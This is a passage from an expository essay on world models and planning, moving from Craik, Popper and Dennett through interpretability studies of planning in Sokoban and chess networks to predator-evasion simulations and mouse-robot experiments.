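The goals may also not be a fair test of general competence. Hardly anyone wants to get through a door on at most three pushes out of ten, and Harwood and colleagues call the class of goals unnatural. A critic could add that an agent given these goals has more or less been asked to state the probabilities, so it is no surprise that an agent that does well knows them. This objection is reasonable against the exact error bound, which depends on questions designed to extract a number, but weaker against the general idea. A robot that has to choose between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer must also pick whichever is more likely to work, and an agent that made such choices well across enough different cases would reveal a good deal about the underlying probabilities.

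Failing the test doesn't show that an agent lacks a model, either. A beginner at chess may know how every piece moves and still lose every game because she makes mistakes when she thinks ahead. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underestimate what such an agent knows, since it measures only the agent's choices. To find out whether an agent has and uses a model, researchers need to locate the model inside the agent, change it, and check whether the agent's choices change to match.

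## How planning reveals a danger before it is met

A world model keeps an agent out of danger only if the agent uses it before acting. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik described how this could work, using the example of an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train. She translates the bridge into numbers, reasons with the numbers, and translates the answer back into a prediction about the bridge. She reaches much the same result as she would by building the bridge and sending a train across to see whether it collapses.

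Craik thought that some machines did the same thing. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations of different frequencies in the way a real tide does, so it could predict the water level even though it looked nothing like the sea. Craik counted something as a model if it works like the process it imitates in the respects that matter at the time. People use models because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a small model in a tank instead of trying out designs on full-size ships.

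Craik suggested that an organism whose brain holds a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and "react to future situations before they arise". The model has to include the organism's own actions because an animal can't work out where to go just by predicting that a river will flood. Craik believed that animals do this to a limited extent, and so avoid some dangers without first being harmed by them repeatedly. He offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that the anatomical evidence was scanty. He also accepted that every model fails at some point because it differs from what it imitates.

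The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about science. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he wrote that Einstein and an amoeba both use trial and error, but Einstein deliberately looks for his errors and lets theories "suffer in our stead". Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, contrasted scientists, who let their false theories die in their place, with the believer, animal or human, who "perishes with his false beliefs". In the same paper he argued that criticism requires language, because people must state a theory outside their own heads before they can examine it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied Popper's remark to animals without language as well.

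### Four creatures at a fallen bridge

Suppose a path forks. The left branch goes through a wood, down a slope too steep to stop on, and across a bridge to fruit worth 10. The right branch goes over a hill to fruit worth 6. The bridge had always held until it collapsed last night, and the collapse is visible from the fork. A fall into the gorge costs 100.

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, described four kinds of creature that would meet this danger in different ways:

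- **Darwinian creatures** inherit fixed behaviour. Some always turn left and fall, while others always turn right and leave more offspring. After many generations nearly all of them turn right, though no individual has learned anything.
- **Skinnerian creatures**, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that bring rewards. One that has done well on the left goes left again, falls, and turns right in future if it survives.
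- **Popperian creatures** test actions internally before performing them. One of these predicts the fall and turns right the first time.
- **Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that they get from others, especially words. A warning from another traveller is enough to send one of them to the right, even in fog.

A Popperian creature's internal test is useful only if it usually favours the actions that would work in reality. Dennett infers that the creature must carry a lot of information about its surroundings, but not a perfect miniature of them, in which a hot stove would actually burn the finger that touched it. He says little about how the test works, and in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) he calls all four creatures deliberate caricatures that only hint at how a real mind might be built.

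### How a planner reaches its decision

A simple planning procedure fills in the missing steps:

1. **Represent the present state.** The planner is at the fork, and the bridge is down.
2. **Generate actions.** It can go left or right. If it goes left, it can later stop in the wood or carry on.
3. **Predict results.** Carrying on through the wood leads down the slope and into the gorge. Stopping in the wood leads to no fruit, and going right leads to the fruit beyond the hill.
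4. **Value the end states.** The gorge is worth -100, the wood 0 and the fruit on the right 6.
5. **Pass the values back.** Once in the wood, the planner would do better to stop than to carry on, so reaching the wood is worth 0. Going left is therefore worth 0, and going right is worth 6.
6. **Choose.** The planner turns right.

The fifth step is the least obvious. The planner can't value its first move until it knows what it would do later, so it starts at the end and works backwards. In symbols, the value of any state before the end is

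$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,V(s')$$

- $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$. The planner sets the values of the end states directly.
- $P_{ss'}(a)$ is, as before, the probability of getting from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$.
- The sum is the average value of the states that an action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
- $\max_a$ means that the planner takes the action with the highest average.

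The planner has never fallen into this gorge, so its prediction must come from other knowledge. It knows where the left path leads, and it knows that unsupported objects fall, which it may have learned by watching a stone roll off a ledge.

Some animals learn well but cannot use what they have watched to predict what their own actions would do. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) gives the example of an animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch. The animal could learn to expect fruit on windy days without realising that it could shake the branch itself. He describes an experiment in which Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle of this kind. The children produced the effect themselves, but the crows only repeated actions that had already earned them food.

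### What an agent with cached values does

Another agent at the fork keeps one cached value for each path, which is a running estimate of what the path pays. After each trip it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

- $Q$ is the cached value of the path.
- $r$ is the reward from the latest trip.
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the difference between reward and estimate by which the agent corrects its estimate. Here it is 0.1.

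After many trips the cached values have settled at 10 for left and 6 for right. The agent can see the gap where the bridge was, but only a new reward can change its cached values, so it goes left and falls. The value of left then becomes

$$10 + 0.1 \times (-100 - 10) = -1.$$

On the next trip the agent turns right, but it had to fall to learn this. With a learning rate of 0.03, the first fall would have lowered the value of going left only to 6.7, and the agent would have gone left and fallen again.

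Caution learned this way can also outlast the danger. If somebody rebuilds the bridge, the planner sees it and goes left again, but the other agent keeps turning right because it gets no new reward from a path it doesn't take. Even if it sometimes went left at random, it would need ten safe crossings to raise the value of left from -1 to above 6.

### Uncertain bridges and short plans

In fog the planner may not know whether the bridge is still standing. If $p$ is the probability that it is, setting out to cross it is worth $10p - 100(1-p)$ on average. This is better than the 6 on the right only if

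$$p > \frac{106}{110} \approx 0.964.$$

A planner that is 95% sure of the bridge should still turn right, because the left path is worth only 4.5 on average. If the loss from a fall were 1,000 instead of 100, the planner would need to be more than 99.6% sure to justify going left. The agent with cached values can't make this calculation because it has no estimate of whether the bridge is standing.

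A planner can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. The bridge is three steps from the fork, after the wood and the slope. If the planner looks only two steps ahead, its predictions end on the slope, and it has to estimate the slope's value some other way. The obvious estimate is the 10 that the slope has always led to, so it goes left. If it takes both steps before planning again, it predicts the fall only when it is on the slope and can't stop. It would have escaped if it had planned again in the wood.

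Looking further ahead takes more computation. With three possible actions at every step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, accept that people and other animals use models to make predictions and choose actions, but stress how much computation this requires. Mugan and MacIver found with simulated prey that how much an animal gains from looking further ahead depends on its surroundings.

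An agent with cached values, by contrast, only has to compare two numbers. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan describe a trade-off between simple computation and flexible use of experience. They think the brain has a separate system for each, with the flexible one associated with the prefrontal cortex and the simpler one with part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. An animal could then rely on habit for its daily walk and plan only when something had changed.

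### One model for a new goal

The planner can use its model for more than finding fruit. Suppose there is a spring in the wood on the left and no water on the right. The bridge is still down, and the agent has plenty of fruit but is thirsty, so a drink is worth 8. The planner changes only the values of the end states in its model. Stopping at the spring is now worth 8, going right is worth nothing, and the gorge is still worth -100. The planner goes left, drinks and stays off the slope, though it has never made a trip for water.

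The agent that has fallen once still has cached values of -1 for left and 6 for right, so it goes right and finds no water. The value of right drops to 5.4, then to 4.86, and keeps approaching zero without falling below it, so the agent never tries left again unless it sometimes acts at random. A separate set of values for water would solve the problem, but the agent would have to learn them by trying the paths again.

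Psychologists use a similar change to find out why a rat presses a lever for food. They let the rat eat until it no longer wants the food, and then give it the lever again. Edward Tolman thought that a rat presses because it expects food. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, such a rat should press less once it is full, and should stop if pressing no longer produces food. On Edward Thorndike's older theory, past rewards have strengthened the habit of pressing, so a full rat should press as before until new experience weakens the habit. The planner at the fork behaves like Tolman's rat, and the agent with cached values behaves like Thorndike's.

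### A reactive agent trained on fallen bridges

A single right turn is poor evidence of planning. A reactive agent that had trained on fallen bridges would also turn right when it saw one, as reliably as the planner and probably faster.

Godfrey-Smith criticises Dennett on similar grounds. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) counts mammals, birds, reptiles and fish as Popperian because they use information from their surroundings to sort their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith replies that simple association is enough for this. An animal that has often heard wood crack just before something hurt it may back away from a creaking bridge without considering where either path leads. He would call a creature Popperian only if it assesses the consequences of an action internally. People clearly do this, and he thinks some other mammals and birds might. His standard is better here, since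 an animal could meet Dennett's without performing any step of the planning procedure after the second.

Dennett later discussed a case that falls between the two. A rat that becomes ill just once after eating something with a new taste may from then on reject food with that taste before swallowing any. Dennett describes this as a less demanding substitute for a model that involves more understanding, and notes that the rat is easy to trick because it relies so heavily on one association.

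Dennett takes a more striking example from a study of beavers by Lars Wilsson. The sound of running water makes beavers look for something to block the flow, which normally helps them repair leaks in their dams. When Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers on dry land, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Evolution had prepared them to respond to a sound that nearly always meant a leak, but it had not prepared them for loudspeakers.

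A planner has the advantage in situations it hasn't met before. It can apply what it knows about falling to a missing bridge, a washed-out path or a hole in the ice, provided its model represents them correctly. A reactive agent that has seen only missing bridges may have no useful response to the other two. Someone could train it on those as well, but it would need suitable examples of each danger beforehand, and if it learned only from its own accidents, it would have to survive them.

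A reactive agent that stored a separate response to each situation would, like a lookup table, become impractically large as the number of possible situations grew. Twenty bridges, each either standing or down, can form just over a million patterns, while a planner needs only one map that marks the state of each bridge. Training can, however, produce agents that respond well to patterns they have never seen. If an agent trained on a few thousand patterns found safe routes in nearly all the others, an observer couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had learned a very good set of reactions or had learned to work out routes.

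## Planning found inside systems trained only to react

When an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it is reacting or planning, researchers can sometimes look inside it. This is easiest with a neural network, a program that runs its input through layers of simple arithmetic, using millions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can read and change every number in the network. Some networks with no built-in planner are now good at games that seem to require planning, so researchers can check whether they have learned to plan or manage without it.

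### A network that learned to push boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues used the game in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) to test whether a network could learn to plan without dedicated planning machinery. Their training was model-free, meaning the network learned by trying moves and collecting rewards, without being given a world model or a method for comparing sequences of moves. The best design rivalled systems with built-in planners. It also solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move, which would be surprising if it could only react.

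In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this design. They would count the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

To look for plans they used probes. A probe is a small program, trained separately, that tries to read one particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The Sokoban network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers, and updates them three times before every move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to answer two questions about each square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will it next push a box off it? The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The probe gives each answer a score:

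$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

- $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that the network holds for the square.
- $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights for answer $k$, which the probe learns by comparing $g$ with what the agent later does.
- $\ell_k$ is the score, found by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score wins.

The probe chooses among five answers and has only 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's internal numbers. These did much worse, so the network must have computed most of what the successful probes read. When drawn on the board as arrows, the answers usually formed routes from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network started on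 an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

### Changing the plan to see what the agent does

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads, because that information may only correlate with the plan. Changing the numbers inside the network and watching what the agent does therefore gives stronger evidence.

The network evidently acts on the information that the probes detect. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level in 98.8% of cases. Random numbers of similar size had this effect in only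 27.8%. The same method made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, against 4.1% with random numbers, but in only 56.2% when applied in the first layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's numbers directly store the direction in which a box will leave a square. Connections between these numbers extend a route one square at a time in that direction. The connections therefore encode where a push would take a box, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, and when two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the network's memory of these routes cut the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for wiping its other memory.

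Taufeeque and colleagues also showed how a probe can mislead. The earlier probes gave some weight to numbers that were only correlated with the plan. When the researchers tried to change the agent's next move in ordinary levels, they succeeded 21% of the time using probes for the agent's own path and 53% of the time using the numbers they had identified directly.

Extra time to compute improves the agent's plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the plan they decoded predicted its later moves more accurately as the network went on computing. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as its plans became decodable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) offers a likely explanation, which is that waiting gives the network time to plan further ahead, instead of accidentally making the level unsolvable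 with an early push. The gain is modest, at 4.7% in the case Taufeeque and colleagues cite.

The network favors short routes mainly because their two ends meet sooner. It doesn't follow the textbook planning procedure of valuing every end state and passing the values back. Its design also suits the game unusually well, because its internal numbers are laid out in the same grid as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

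### Strong chess without search

Unlike the Sokoban network, a chess network that goes through a fixed set of layers once and then moves has no memory and can't go on computing while it waits. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well such a network could play if it learned from a program that searches. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish, which examines many possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting estimates, about 15 billion of them, would have taken one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. Their largest network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays by picking the legal move it rates highest, without examining any continuation.

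The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the positions were in its training data, so it wasn't just looking up answers. However, its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above in-person ratings and because nobody has tested these networks in long games.

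The network's failures are the sort that planning would prevent. Its only input is the current position, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It can also switch between winning plans without completing any, because Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced win as 100%, whether it took three moves or five. They dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the best moves once the game was almost certainly won, so the version that played on Lichess used some search. A chess master who studied the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

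Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of search more directly by running a tournament. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero normally use a network to guide a search, but each can also play from the network alone, either by taking the move the network ranks highest or by comparing its ratings of the positions after each move.

| System | Favoured move | Best-rated next position | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
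| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A 400-point lead means a player should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores. On that scale, Leela with search should take about 93% of the points against a version that chooses moves from its next-position ratings alone. Newer networks have not made search redundant. According to *Chessformer* (2026), Leela's current type of network makes the full engine more than 100 points stronger, and the engine, using both the network and search, has beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

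### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network might look ahead internally even when it runs without an external search algorithm. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the part of Leela that proposes moves. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then checkmates on another square. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it computes for the rook's future square should affect whether it plays the knight move now.

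They tested this with a kind of intervention called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record how much probability it gives the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which that move is much less attractive to it.
3. Copy the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run.
4. Let the original run finish, and see how far the probability of the correct move falls.

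At layer 10 of 15, copying the square of White's second move had an effect equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability from 50% to 13%. For most other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50% to 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first, much as a planner passes later values back to its present choice. Cutting this connection had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify White's second move with 92% accuracy.

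Jenner and colleagues chose positions that would reveal look-ahead. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one didn't, so they make no claim about ordinary positions. They also studied only the best line of play, so a critic could argue that the network had learned the whole combination as a single pattern, as a club player learns a standard checkmate, and never compared it with other lines.

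*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) partly answers this objection. In puzzles with two good lines, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to keep more than one continuation available. Cruz also found faint traces of White's fourth move, but the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

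Leela's network can find the correct move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end, even though the look-ahead connection was still working. Many of these moves were sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats influenced it less, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had previously dropped the correct move. On an ordinary set of puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so responding to those threats sometimes helps.

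Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a simpler lapse in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 29% and ranked another higher. They traced the low probability to a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate but made the network overvalue defence. Without the pawn, the probability rose to 92%. Any program that tried each legal move and checked the result would have found the checkmate.

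### Whether search was unnecessary or done elsewhere

These results could mean that search was never needed, because playing well is mostly a matter of recognising which move suits a position. They could also mean that these systems still depend on search, but a teacher did it beforehand or the network does a limited amount of it internally.

The Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, with no searching teacher, and researchers found a search for routes inside it, so it supports the second reading. The chess evidence is less clear because, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, all the strong searchless networks learned by imitating a stronger and slower teacher. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish, and Leela's learned from the results of its own engine's search. This recalls Block's complaint that his machine's intelligence belonged to its programmers, but unlike his machine,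 these networks handle positions that nobody prepared them for.

A better test of the first reading would be a chess network that became equally strong without any search in its training and showed no look-ahead when researchers examined it. Miłosz and colleagues took a small step towards this by letting a Leela network improve through games against itself without search. It gained about 17 rating points, plus or minus 8, but it started with everything it had already learned from search.

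Testing a network on positions unlike those in its training data also helps show whether it searches for itself or mainly stores the results of its teacher's search. A network that mainly stores results should play much worse on such positions, while one that searches should decline less because the pieces still move the same way.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a network, trained to copy Stockfish's moves, on unfamiliar kinds of chess. The network nearly always made legal moves, even with three queens on the board, which it had never seen in training. Its strategy adapted less well. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came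 last against engines adapted to the game.

This supports the view that much of the network's skill is stored from its teacher, but it isn't decisive. On Lichess the same network was rated 1550 at ordinary chess and 1571 at Chess960, so its rating didn't drop against the opponents it met there. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps them as well as the network, while Stockfish searches as usual. Their network was also far weaker than Ruoss and colleagues', and a stronger one might adapt better.

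Taufeeque and colleagues tested the Sokoban network, which had been trained on 10-by-10 boards, on a 40-by-40 level. It could solve the level once they made the connections that extend its routes 40% stronger. The method it had learned was general enough for a much larger board, but those connections had been too weak to maintain such long routes.

Accuracy on puzzles of different lengths is harder to interpret. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 98.8% with a checkmate in two, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances for error, but that alone doesn't explain the decline, because a network that got each move right 98.8% of the time would still solve 94% of the five-move puzzles. The network may be able to look only a few moves ahead, or it may rely on pattern recognition, which would also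 do worse on long combinations because they vary more and resemble one another less.

Miłosz and colleagues also found that a version of the network trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of a large test set, up from 93.9%, but its strength at playing chess fell by about 260 points. Evidence of look-ahead in puzzles is therefore a poor measure of how much look-ahead contributes to whole games.

The combined evidence counts most against the claim that search was never needed. A network can learn much of what its teacher found by searching, and can look ahead somewhat itself, but a chess network uses the same number of layers for a quiet position as for a dangerous one. An engine that searches can spend longer on the dangerous one. When Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela's full engine enough search, it recovered the winning moves that its network had found and then discarded.

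## Experiments on planning and escape from predators

A prey animal has to choose its moves while the predator is also moving, often out of sight, whereas a chess engine can see all of its opponent's pieces, which stay where they are until it has moved. A simulation can show fairly directly whether planning would help such an animal. Showing that a real mouse plans is much harder, because a mouse that reacts well can look very much like one that thinks ahead.

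### A simulated chase

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety on the far side. The shortest route takes fourteen moves. The predator doesn't know where the prey is going. It moves toward the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random. It covers two squares on half of its turns, so it averages one and a half times the prey's speed.

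The planning prey has a perfect map of the grid and knows exactly what rule the predator follows. Before each move it runs a large number of short simulations:

1. **Place the predator.** If the prey can see the predator, it uses the true position. Otherwise it picks one from a running estimate of where the predator could have gone since the prey last saw it.
2. **Play forward.** The prey simulates its own moves and the predator's replies. It favours moves that did well in earlier simulations, but sometimes tries neglected ones.
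3. **Finish at random.** When the prey reaches a situation that it hasn't simulated before, it adds the situation to its tree of possibilities and plays the rest of the chase with random moves.
4. **Pass the result back.** Survival or capture changes the estimated value of every move that led there.

The prey then makes a move, usually the one with the highest estimate, and plans again from its new position. In the largest version, it simulates 5,000 states before each move. Four directions give 4,096 sequences of six moves and 16,384 of seven, so the prey can examine about six moves ahead. Beyond that, it relies on the random endings, which give only a rough idea of whether a position is safe.

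Mugan and MacIver compared this planner with a prey that acted from habit. For each layout, they collected the routes the 5,000-state planner had survived on. The habit prey picked one of these and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. If it could see the predator at the start, it picked only from routes that had worked against a predator that started in the same place. The reward from each successful run affected how likely the prey was to use that route again.

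### Survival in open and cluttered spaces

In the first set of trials, the grid was empty, like open water. The prey could see only one to five squares ahead, while the predator could see everything. Mugan and MacIver used 20 starting positions for the predator and ran 100 trials from each. Prey that planned survived more often the further they could see, but even with the longest view their average survival rate was no more than about 10%. The range of vision made a large difference when the prey simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states as they planned, but no measurable difference when they simulated only 100.

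In the open grid, the habit prey did about as well as the best planner at every range. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the grid, so a prey that repeated one of them lost little by ignoring the predator. The difference between the two methods was also limited because at least nine in ten prey died with either one.

In the second set, obstacles blocked movement and sight, and nothing else limited how far the prey could see. Mugan and MacIver used 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, with five starting positions for the predator in each. They measured clutter by entropy, which is zero for an empty grid and highest when half the squares are blocked. The table gives each level as the approximate share of blocked squares.

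| Clutter | Squares blocked | The 5,000-state planner against the habit prey |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 5% | No clear difference |
| Middling | 8 to 15% | Planner survives clearly more often |
| Heavy | 19 to 32% | No clear difference |

Survival was highest in moderate clutter, where the planner's average survival rate reached at most about 45%. These layouts had open areas next to sheltered ones, and the best route depended on what the predator did. Without being programmed to use these tactics, the planner moved back and forth behind an obstacle to stay hidden, or drew the predator to one side before going around the other. Heavy clutter left few ways through, so the planner's successful routes were again similar and the habit prey could copy them.

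Planning's advantage depended on how far the prey could see as well as on obstacles. When Mugan and MacIver limited the planner's view to at most five squares in the layouts with the most varied successful routes, the planner often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes. It no longer did clearly better than a prey that relied on habit and had an unlimited view. A planner needs a fair idea of where the predator is to work out a good response.

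The prey did not have to plan all the time, though. Another version followed habit in poorly connected places, such as corners and narrow passages, and started planning as it moved into well-connected ones. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of a prey that planned at every step.

### Whether a reactive prey could have done as well

The habit prey was a weak comparison for the planner. Once it had set off, it couldn't turn aside even if the predator stood in its path. A good reactive agent would respond to the predator at every move without simulating anything. This grid has only about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions, so a table holding one move for each would fit easily on any computer. The prey would need some memory for times when the predator was hidden. If it stored where it last saw the predator and how many moves ago, up to twenty, the table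 would grow to about a million entries.

Mugan and MacIver did not test such an agent. They wanted both kinds of prey to start with the same knowledge, and thought that training the habits separately would have made any difference hard to interpret. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of sticking to a routine, but the result at middling clutter only compares planning with fixed routines. It doesn't show that planning beats the best reactive policy.

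Comparing weaker and stronger planners gives better evidence that looking further ahead helps. A prey that simulates only 100 states also responds to the predator at every move, so it doesn't have the habit prey's handicap. Extra simulation still improved survival, especially at intermediate levels of clutter. However, a planner restricted to 100 states is not the same as a well-trained reactive agent.

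The planner also has perfect knowledge, whereas a real animal may have an outdated map and may never have met this kind of predator before. Mugan and MacIver say they gave the prey a perfect map to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how it learns, and they expect their planner's performance to be an upper limit on what animals can do. They also say brains are unlikely to plan this way, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A single trial in a cluttered grid took about two hours to compute.

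A reactive table works for only one layout. If somebody moves the obstacles, many of its entries will be wrong, while the planner only needs a new map.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that life on land may have favoured the evolution of planning. When vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see roughly a hundred times farther. An underwater animal often has about a second to respond to what it sees, which leaves little time for planning. Using a measure of how gaps are distributed in a landscape, Mugan and MacIver matched their grids to real habitats and found that the grids where planning worked better than habit resembled savanna. The simulation makes their suggestion plausible, but the evidence from living animals is mixed. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in birds and mammals. Mugan and MacIver prefer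 the explanation that planning also requires a large, fast brain, which warm-blooded animals are better able to sustain.

### Mice that peek at a robot and draw it away

To study real animals in similar conditions, Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, built a six-sided arena 2.34 metres across with movable obstacles. Thirsty mice had to cross it to reach water while a wheeled robot hunted them. A computer worked out whether the mouse would be visible from the robot's position. The robot drove towards the mouse if it was visible and otherwise searched places hidden from its view. When it came within 32 centimetres of the mouse, it fired two blasts of air. The blasts made mice keep well away, whereas with the air switched off some climbed onto the robot and rode it.

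In an arena without obstacles, the mice ran fast along the walls, much as the simulated prey had done. Only two mice took part in that version. Eight others faced the robot among obstacles at a middling level of clutter, and their behaviour was far more varied than it was after the robot had gone:

| Behaviour among obstacles | With the robot | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of route | 420 cm | 340 cm |
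| Distinct groups of routes per mouse | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Speed | 68 cm/s | 115 cm/s |
| Pauses near the entrance, per trial | 2.8 | 1.2 |

This fits the simulation, but a reactive mouse that turned away whenever it saw the robot would produce much the same figures. Its routes would also be longer and more varied, because the robot was in a different place each time.

All eight mice showed two behaviours that were more elaborate and look more like planning. In what Lai and colleagues call peeking, a mouse retreated, stopped between two obstacles with most of its body hidden, and turned so that both eyes could see the robot. It then set off on a route that avoided the robot. In baiting, a mouse saw the robot, went back to a safe place near the entrance and waited. When the robot came close, the mouse ran round it and reached the water.

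Peeking is a good way for a mouse to get information. If the mouse then avoids a robot it can no longer see, it must have retained some information about where the robot was, but it need not have worked out what would happen on each route. Mice also peeked after the robot had gone, so peeking may be a general habit of checking before crossing open ground.

Lai and colleagues themselves offer a simpler explanation of baiting, which doesn't require the mouse to expect the robot to leave the exit unguarded. This weakens baiting as evidence of planning. In their explanation, the mouse sets out for the water, meets the robot, freezes in fright, and then flees as the robot gets larger in its view. The robot drives towards any mouse it can see, so a mouse that retreats but stays in sight will draw the robot away from the exit, whether or not the mouse intends to. The mouse could then easily get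 past the robot because it was nearly three times as fast. In earlier tests with faster robots, mice tended to run along the walls instead.

Lai and colleagues also picked their examples by hand, 15 of peeking and 10 of baiting, so the examples don't show how often either tactic worked. A better test would have the robot stop following mice that retreat. A mouse that was setting a trap should then soon give up waiting near the entrance, while one that was only frightened should keep retreating.

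### A planner fast enough to match the mice

Mice may not have time to plan during a chase. Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, measured how much time they have. Two mice made 230 crossings of the same kind of arena and avoided the robot's air blast in 86% of them. A running mouse covered the 11 centimetres between neighbouring cells in about 150 milliseconds, so a computer that planned at every cell would have to finish each plan within that time.

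In a simulation that paused for computation, a planner like Mugan and MacIver's had to examine about 175,000 branches before each move to match the mice. Espinosa and colleagues' hardware had time to examine only about 1,000.

The new planner considers only moves between places where the view changes sharply, such as the end of a wall or the gap between two obstacles. In an abandoned factory with a broken window, heaps of rubble and a few columns, someone hiding from a gunman would need to consider only the window and the columns. The planner finds such places from the map, assumes that the prey will take the shortest path from one to the next, and considers a change of direction only when the prey arrives. This reduced the required number of branches to about 100.

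Espinosa and colleagues then let each planner control a virtual mouse that moved as fast as a real one, against the physical robot. Over 100 trials each, only the new planner avoided the robot about as often as the real mice had.

The experiment answers the objection about time, at least for a computer, by showing that planning can be fast enough for a chase if the planner chooses sensibly where to think. The experiment doesn't show that the mice used this method or any other planning, because two agents can reach the same success rate in different ways. The success rate also isn't comparable with those in the earlier simulation, where the predator was faster than the prey.

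### Trained agents that take more risks

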